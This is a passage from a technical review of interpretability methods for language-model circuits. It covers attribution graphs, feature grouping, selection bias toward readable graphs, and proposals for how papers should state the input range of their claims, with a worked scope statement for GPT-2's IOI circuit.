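
Here V is the fixed weight from feature s to feature t, a(s) and a(t) are their activations, and E is an average over a sample of text. A pair that is never active together gets an adjusted weight of zero, which makes the remaining connections much easier to interpret. But the adjusted weights depend on the sample, so the same two features could have a strong connection in a news corpus and none in a code corpus. The global graph therefore still has an input domain, the corpus. It also tends to miss inhibition, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one it reliably switches off.

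### Grouping features by their behaviour on other prompts

Graphs for different prompts are easier to compare if researchers can recognize features that play the same role. Lindsey and colleagues grouped such features by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules instead. A language model writes a few short *probe prompts* about the concepts in each graph's original prompt. The researchers record where each feature is most active on these prompts and group features that behave alike.

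In Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, the rules label one feature as promoting the output "capital". On the probe prompts, this feature is active on "is", "the" and "as", mainly just before "capital". In the Dallas prompt it is most active on "is", so that prompt alone would suggest that the feature detects the word "is".

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change one answer into another. They suppressed the groups for one state, such as those for its city, name and capital, and amplified the corresponding groups for a second state. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention patterns change in response. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. Hand-labelled groups for the Dallas graph did so for 38, and random features did so for none.

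They then ran the test on every pair of states and on three kinds of question they had not used to develop the method.

| Question | Pairs tested | Redirected with labelled groups | Redirected with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
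| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This evidence is much broader than a few chosen swaps, and it includes the failures. It also shows that success on one kind of factual question poorly predicts success on another. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. The 72.8% for capitals is the share of pairs for which any attempt succeeded, not the share of prompts on which the model uses the two-step route. They ran a similar search with random features, so the comparison is fair, but the rate for one intervention fixed in advance would be lower. As with the planted rhymes, a successful swap shows that these features can control the answer, but not necessarily how the model usually finds it.

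*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the descriptions as well as the grouping. It traces individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across a dataset of questions about state capitals. Each neuron gets a profile for every prompt, which records the input words that activated it and the answers it made more or less likely. The method groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model describes each group. A second model then predicts the group's profile from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

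For eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", automated descriptions predicted the relevant input words about as well as human ones (average correlation 0.77 compared with 0.78) and predicted the answers better (0.81 compared with 0.65). A description that works over a dataset is more informative than a label based on one graph. But the method keeps the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions and scores them on the same prompts used to write them, so the scores don't show how well a description would work on new questions.

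The groups don't show how common a mechanism is either. The method compares two neurons by averaging the similarity of their profiles over the prompts where both survive pruning. If their similarity is 0.9 on each of those prompts, the average is 0.9 whether they appear together on 2 prompts out of 50 or on all 50. This is a sensible way to find neurons with the same role, but a claim about what the model usually does would need a separate count of how often the group is active and affects the answer.

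### Features that recur

Another approach is to build graphs for many prompts and see which features recur. Franco and colleagues found their two families of IOI circuits in a similar way. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. Their graphs explain the probe's score rather than the model's next token. For example, they can trace what makes toxic language detectable in Gemma-2-2B even when the model's continuation is harmless.

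Palit and colleagues built attribution graphs for 100 prompts on each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of the graph varied from prompt to prompt. They conclude that the graphs share a stable core.

Such a core exists, but it is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it sounds. If a random feature appears in 2% of graphs, one that appears 6 times as often is still missing from 88% of them. The choice of features also favours common ones, because a feature active on only one or two prompts can't do much to predict scores across 100. A recurring feature may also reflect something the prompts share other than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of the 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and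 negative reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review.

The core may also have little effect on what the model writes. When Palit and colleagues ablated features found only in the toxicity probe's graphs, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next token never changed. Ablating features found only in the next-token graphs changed that token every time and barely affected the score. Evidence about how the model detects toxicity would therefore need to be supplemented before it could support a claim about how the model responds to it.

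### Pooling over phrasings

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for the features involved in a single fact. They edit the model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, build a graph before and after the edit, and look for features whose role has changed. To make the result less dependent on one sentence, their software can repeat this for several phrasings of the fact. It gives each feature a score on each phrasing and combines the scores with a *power mean*:

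M = [(s₁^ρ + s₂^ρ + … + sₘ^ρ) / m]^(1/ρ)

Here s₁ to sₘ are the feature's scores on m phrasings, and the exponent ρ determines whether the result favours features that recur or features that stand out once. Suppose that one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on the first and 0 on the others. For the second feature,

- with ρ = ½, M = [(√4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4]² = 0.25
- with ρ = 2, M = √[(4² + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4] = 2

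The first feature gets 1 either way. An ordinary average (ρ = 1) would give both features 1, so it would not distinguish them.

| Scores on four phrasings | ρ = ½ ("breadth") | Ordinary average | ρ = 2 ("peak") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

The breadth score is the better guide for a claim about what usually happens. The peak score can reveal a feature that matters only for one wording, which may indicate a second mechanism. A large difference between the two scores is a good reason to look at the phrasings separately. However, the software drops any feature that becomes more active on some phrasings and less active on others, and such a feature could be what distinguishes two mechanisms.

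Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so nobody yet knows whether a high breadth score predicts that a feature will matter on a new phrasing. Their other results suggest that recurrence may also mislead. One feature ranked highly in 12 of 25 edits to mostly unrelated facts, and they suspect it reflects the editing method rather than anything the model has learned about those facts.

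### Prompts chosen for their readable graphs

Researchers publish the attribution graphs they can understand, which makes it harder to generalize from them, but this selection matters little for the first two claims. If the model reached "Austin" through "Texas" on one prompt, that remains true however many other prompts produced unreadable graphs. Selecting the interventions that work best can still bias the results. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm that an effect exists but exaggerates its size.

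For a claim about what usually happens, the objection is decisive. Suppose that a quarter of the prompts in some class have readable graphs, and that 90% of these show the same mechanism. If u is the share of the other prompts that use it, the share for the whole class is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × u

This could be anything from 22.5% to 97.5%. Assuming that u is also 90% would be optimistic, because readability depends partly on the mechanism. Graphs tend to be uninformative for prompts where the important computation happens in attention, so readable graphs overrepresent computation in the MLP blocks.

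A random sample would remove this bias if researchers kept the prompts with unreadable graphs. They could use a few readable prompts to form a hypothesis and then fix a test for it, including how to choose the features, how strongly to change them and what result counts as success. For capitals, the test might be to swap one state's features for another's. The test wouldn't require a readable graph for each prompt, so they could apply it to every prompt in a new random sample. If 270 of 300 prompts passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate across the class would be about 87% to 93%. Even if all 300 passed, up to about 1% of the class could still be exceptions.

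Some failures would be ambiguous because the model may have used another mechanism or the transcoder may lack the right features, as with the poems that showed no sign of planning. Researchers could partly separate these cases by reporting how much of each graph consists of error terms. They could also trace some failures individually, including failures on prompts that nobody would have chosen as examples.

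## How to state the input range of a claim

Readers of a circuit paper can usually work out which prompts the researchers used, but not which other prompts the claim is meant to cover. Several groups have proposed lists of what such a paper should report, but most items concern the measurement or the circuit, and only a few concern the inputs.

### What the experiment measured

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, the field that studies when evidence can show what causes what. They ask for three things:

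- the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in logit difference when researchers patch a given head
- the *intervention class*, which is the set of changes researchers make to measure it, such as replacing that head's output with its output on a reference prompt
- the *equivalence class*, which is the set of explanations the evidence can't tell apart

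They illustrate the last item with two iron filings, only one of them magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, the IOI templates can't reveal the role of "and" in the position signal, because every template contains that word.

Joshi and colleagues also sort questions by the three levels of Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*: association, intervention and counterfactual. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one below it. The table uses their example, a model's refusal of harmful requests.

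| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the result holds for new jailbreaks. |
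| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in activations would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

A paper has to state the level of a claim and its range of inputs separately, because a higher level does not mean a wider range. The counterfactual answer is the strongest kind of causal claim in the table, but it covers only a single prompt.

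Joshi and colleagues think that ordinary patching can't answer counterfactual questions, because these also require a model of what stays fixed when an activation changes. This is debatable for a neural network, because we can inspect its whole computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats a network and its input distribution as already forming a causal model. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed keeps the prompt and the weights fixed, which seems to be all a counterfactual question needs. Joshi and colleagues themselves describe it as an open problem to determine when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

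A pilot study used a language model to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allows, typically because a paper reported a patching result as "the circuit". The average for papers on circuit discovery was 64%. These figures are rough, since the overall share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven language models repeated the coding. The paper also treats individual words inconsistently. For example, the study counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist at the end of the paper counts "X encodes Y" as a claim about association.

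That checklist has seven items. Authors fill in the quantity they measured, the level of their method and the level of their claim, then check that the method's level is at least as high as the claim's. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the conditions they varied, such as templates, random seeds and ablation methods. The last item reads "This applies to: (and not beyond)". In the example, a claim applies to English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but not to other languages, larger models or different tasks.

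Only this last item addresses the input range, but the example names just a task, which is not specific enough to determine whether the claim covers a particular sentence.

### Carrying a result to new inputs

The same framework includes *transportability*, the study of when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues apply it to head 9.6, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit. Patching this head changes the model's answer on the tested prompts, but extending that result to all IOI-like prompts would require a separate test.

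In the simplest case, the old and new inputs contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions, and the effect for each kind is the same in both. Then

effect on new inputs = Σₖ P(k) × effect(k)

where P(k) is the share of kind k among the new inputs.

The measurements by Nainani and colleagues show how this works. On ordinary IOI prompts, the full model's average logit difference was 0.365 higher than the circuit's. On prompts that repeat both names, it was 0.604 lower. If a fraction q of the new inputs repeat both names and the rest are ordinary, the average gap is

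0.365(1 − q) − 0.604q = 0.365 − 0.969q

At q = 0.38 the gap is roughly zero, so the circuit would match the model on average while being wrong about both kinds of prompt. Researchers should therefore report the effect for each kind as well as the total.

The formula can't be applied to a kind of prompt nobody has tested, such as one that refers back to John as "he". It also fails if the kinds of prompt are too broad. For example, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on prompts that repeat both names was 1.23 with Wang and colleagues' wording and 2.12 with Nainani and colleagues', so you can't simply reweight a result from one study for use in the other.

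Causal inference has formal criteria for when such a transfer is valid, but Joshi and colleagues say interpretability research has mostly not adopted them. They leave open whether the criteria could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

### Which circuit, and how researchers compared it

Sheng and Fu focus more on what researchers mean by "the circuit". They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters on short proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model reads the premises and the goal, then predicts the next *tactic*, a command that advances the proof. Four tasks use one rule each, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. Five others combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". The names and irrelevant premises vary at random while the rules stay fixed, so differences between circuits can't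 come from a change in the task.

In one comparison, Sheng and Fu used an ordinary model and one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each model, they took the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. The two sets overlapped by 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the models share much of a circuit.

However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by list order, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. Overlap between groups of connections was only 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline that took the scores into account.

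Other conclusions were more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the relative size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or treated a head's query and key inputs as separate nodes. For one type of circuit, though, it changed under the strictest limit on how much ablation could increase the model's loss.

They recommend that a study state:

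- which graph it reports, for example a compact circuit or a broader one that includes supporting components
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold
- the scoring and tie-breaking rules
- the random baseline
- whether a head's query and key inputs count as one node or two
- the level of comparison behind the claim, such as heads or connections
- any boundary tests or negative controls that limit the interpretation

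Only the last item concerns inputs, and Sheng and Fu's boundary tests are a good argument for it. Their most accurate group of models was right on 95.79% of new proofs from the same generator. Accuracy fell to 0.51% with a different arrangement of irrelevant premises, 2.92% with the goal written first, and 0.42% on more deeply nested proofs. Sheng and Fu therefore limit their findings to the original generator. The tests measured the models' accuracy, not the circuits' faithfulness, but a model that is nearly always wrong has little correct behaviour for a circuit to explain.

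*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses inputs more directly, asking researchers to specify the input distribution and the behaviour, the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. It also asks for uncertainty estimates, comparisons with suitably randomized networks, and a list of alternatives that remain unresolved. These requirements are meant to guard against a problem illustrated by the brain-scanning study in the title, where standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. Interpretability methods can similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

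Narrowing a claim's input range protects it from exceptions but leaves more explanations that fit equally well. If several explanations answer every question on a list correctly, removing questions won't rule any of them out. Similarly, a circuit that matches the model on every English sentence also matches it on a set of 15 sentence templates, but many circuits that match it on the templates would fail on other sentences.

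### Constraints on generality

Psychologists have had the same problem with samples of people, situations and stimuli. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) observed that few papers identify the population their findings are about, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one. They proposed that every empirical paper include a statement identifying and justifying its target populations.

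*Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* recommends these statements for its own field. In them, authors list the features of the participants, materials, procedure and context that they think are necessary for the effect, the features they think are irrelevant, and the "known unknowns" that might matter but that they didn't vary.

According to FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes training in open research, readers should assume that unlisted conditions don't matter. Authors who don't mention the wording of inputs therefore can't blame it later for a failure. This convention is a good remedy for claims that gain a new exception after every bad result. The blog post *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences* complains that authors often remember such conditions only when someone fails to replicate their work.

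Simons and colleagues argued in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) that it is often impossible to decide afterwards whether a second study repeated the first. The results for prompts that repeat both names are an example. The later figure of 2.12 would count against Wang and colleagues if they had listed the wording of the extra sentence as irrelevant, but it would be a new finding about wording if they had listed it as a known unknown. They did neither, so it is unclear how to interpret the figure.

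SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017) describes how the idea reached ecologists soon after psychologists began to discuss it. But endorsements don't show how many papers include such a statement, or whether writing one makes authors more careful.

Evidence from medicine suggests that acknowledging limits doesn't ensure that authors narrow their claims. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a survey of 300 biomedical papers, reports that 219 acknowledged at least one limitation, but 84% of those did not temper their conclusions. Only 16 papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a more recent review, reports that more than 52% of articles made generalized claims even though they acknowledged limits on generalizability. Broader claims were not clearly linked to higher citation rates, so authors may lose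 little by being precise.

These surveys covered ordinary discussions of limitations, not the more specific constraints-on-generality statements. Still, they are a reason to state the input range of a circuit claim next to the claim, including in the abstract, and not only in a section near the end.

### Three ways to specify a domain

Authors could state a claim's input domain by listing the dataset, describing the generator that produced it, or defining the domain as all inputs that the model handles by the same mechanism.

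Listing the dataset is the most exact way to state the input range. Anyone can rerun the experiment on the same prompts, and an average over the full list describes that list without sampling error. But a claim limited to 1,000 listed prompts implies nothing about other prompts, and hardly anyone cares about the list itself.

Describing the prompt generator extends the claim to prompts nobody has run. The generator fixes the probability of every prompt, so other researchers can draw a new sample and estimate an average or a percentile. A full description includes the templates, the word lists, how often each is used, and any rule for discarding prompts. The dataset's name isn't enough, because versions of the indirect object identification (IOI) dataset differ in their places and objects.

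A generator gives a claim a precise input range, but there is no reason to expect the mechanism to stop working at the same boundary. A generator varies only what its author thought to vary. The IOI generator treats a necklace like any other object, although the circuit apparently handles it differently. The generator also excludes nearly every natural sentence, including many on which the circuit may work.

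A domain defined by shared mechanism would depend on how the model processes inputs rather than on the researcher's idea of the task. It could include newspaper sentences that look nothing like the templates and exclude template prompts that the model processes differently. Rai and colleagues' method of grouping prompts before the search is a step toward defining domains this way.

Defining a claim's domain as wherever the claim holds risks circularity, as with Strevens's account of hedges, because no prompt could then count against the claim. Researchers can again avoid this by choosing in advance a test for the mechanism that doesn't depend on the circuit's faithfulness or the model's answer. But they have to run the test on each new prompt, so readers can't use it to know beforehand which prompts the claim covers.

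Inputs can also share a mechanism to varying degrees. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found separate circuits for retrieving each of eight objects from a list. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an edge overlap of 0.60 to 0.76. As the distance between positions grew, the overlap fell steadily, reaching 0.41 between the first and last, and faithfulness transferred less well. These results show no clear boundary between domains, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff.

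The three options are best used together because they serve different purposes. The dataset lets others check the calculation, and the generator defines the population that a score describes. The mechanism gives researchers a reason to expect the circuit to work on other inputs, which they can then test. Researchers should also specify the domain separately from the algorithm, as in Woodward's independent specification, so that they can revise the domain after a later result without rewriting the explanation.

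### Judging a claim by its use

Some researchers think an explanation's usefulness matters more than stating exactly which inputs it covers. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to choose measurable proxy tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal. On this view, a feature that helps to catch harmful outputs is useful even if no one can say exactly which inputs it responds to.

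If a company tests a monitor on a random sample of the requests the monitor will have to screen, the error rate on that sample is better evidence about the monitor than any account of its mechanism. But the company has still stated an input range, which is the set of requests it sampled from. If users start writing in another language or find a new kind of jailbreak, the test no longer covers their requests.

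Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it depends on something that also matters outside the proxy. They point to classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and to edited models that went back to their old answers when someone rephrased the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view of explanation, but warns that a method can do well on a benchmark of usefulness by chance unless researchers include a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

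Authors who judge a claim by its use also have to state that use. For example, the IOI circuit's high accuracy on prompts that repeat both names is a success if the goal is to get the right name, but not if the goal is to predict the model's mistakes.

### A statement for the IOI circuit

The claim is that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small choose the name that completes a sentence by suppressing the repeated name. A statement of its range could read as follows:

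- **Inputs tested:** Prompts generated from 15 templates, each in two name orders, with 100 first names and 20 words for places and objects, all single tokens. Every prompt joins two names with "and", repeats one of them, and ends with "to".
- **Reference inputs:** Prompts from the same templates with three different names. Heads outside the circuit take their average output over these prompts, calculated separately for each template and token position. The MLP blocks run normally.
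- **Measure:** The logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name. The circuit's average is 3.10 and the full model's is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87%. This is an average and sets no limit on the error for any one prompt.
- **Inputs expected to work, and why:** Other single-token first names in these templates, because the name movers copied the name they attended to in more than 95% of tests. Possibly also new sentences that join two such names with "and", repeat exactly one, and call for the other, because they contain the cues the heads seem to use. If patching the S-inhibition heads on such sentences leaves attention to the repeated name unchanged, the claim does not extend to them.
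- **Known exceptions:** Prompts that repeat both names, where the algorithm has no answer and S2 hacking makes the circuit outperform the model. Some prompts from the tested templates, often ones that mention a kiss or a necklace, where the model is right and the circuit confidently wrong. Most prompts on which the model itself chooses the wrong name.
- **Not tested with these heads:** Names of more than one token, pronouns, three or more people, objects outside the list, and natural text. Also names joined by a word other than "and", which changes the position signal.

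Published proposals support most of these lines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for the input distribution and the measure of error. Joshi and colleagues' intervention class covers the reference inputs. The lines on expected inputs and the reasons for them follow Simons and colleagues, and the line on known exceptions resembles Sheng and Fu's boundary tests. The untested inputs are what psychologists call known unknowns.

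Some of these details are new to this report. The reference inputs have their own line because a different choice can push the same circuit's score above 100% or below zero. The measure is labeled as an average or a bound because the worst prompts are much worse than the average. The expected inputs are listed with a result that would refute the expectation, so that the reason given for it can't become circular. The six-line format is also new, and nobody has tested whether it helps readers apply a claim correctly.

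A paper that states the input range of its claim would still need to describe how the researchers extracted the circuit and which other circuits fit the evidence equally well.

The scope statement would also need updating. Wang and colleagues could have written much of it in 2022, including the exception for prompts that repeat both names, but they had no reason to suspect that the object mattered. Under the convention from psychology, leaving the object out would have committed them to claiming that it makes no difference, and the later failures on kisses and necklaces would have been evidence against that claim.
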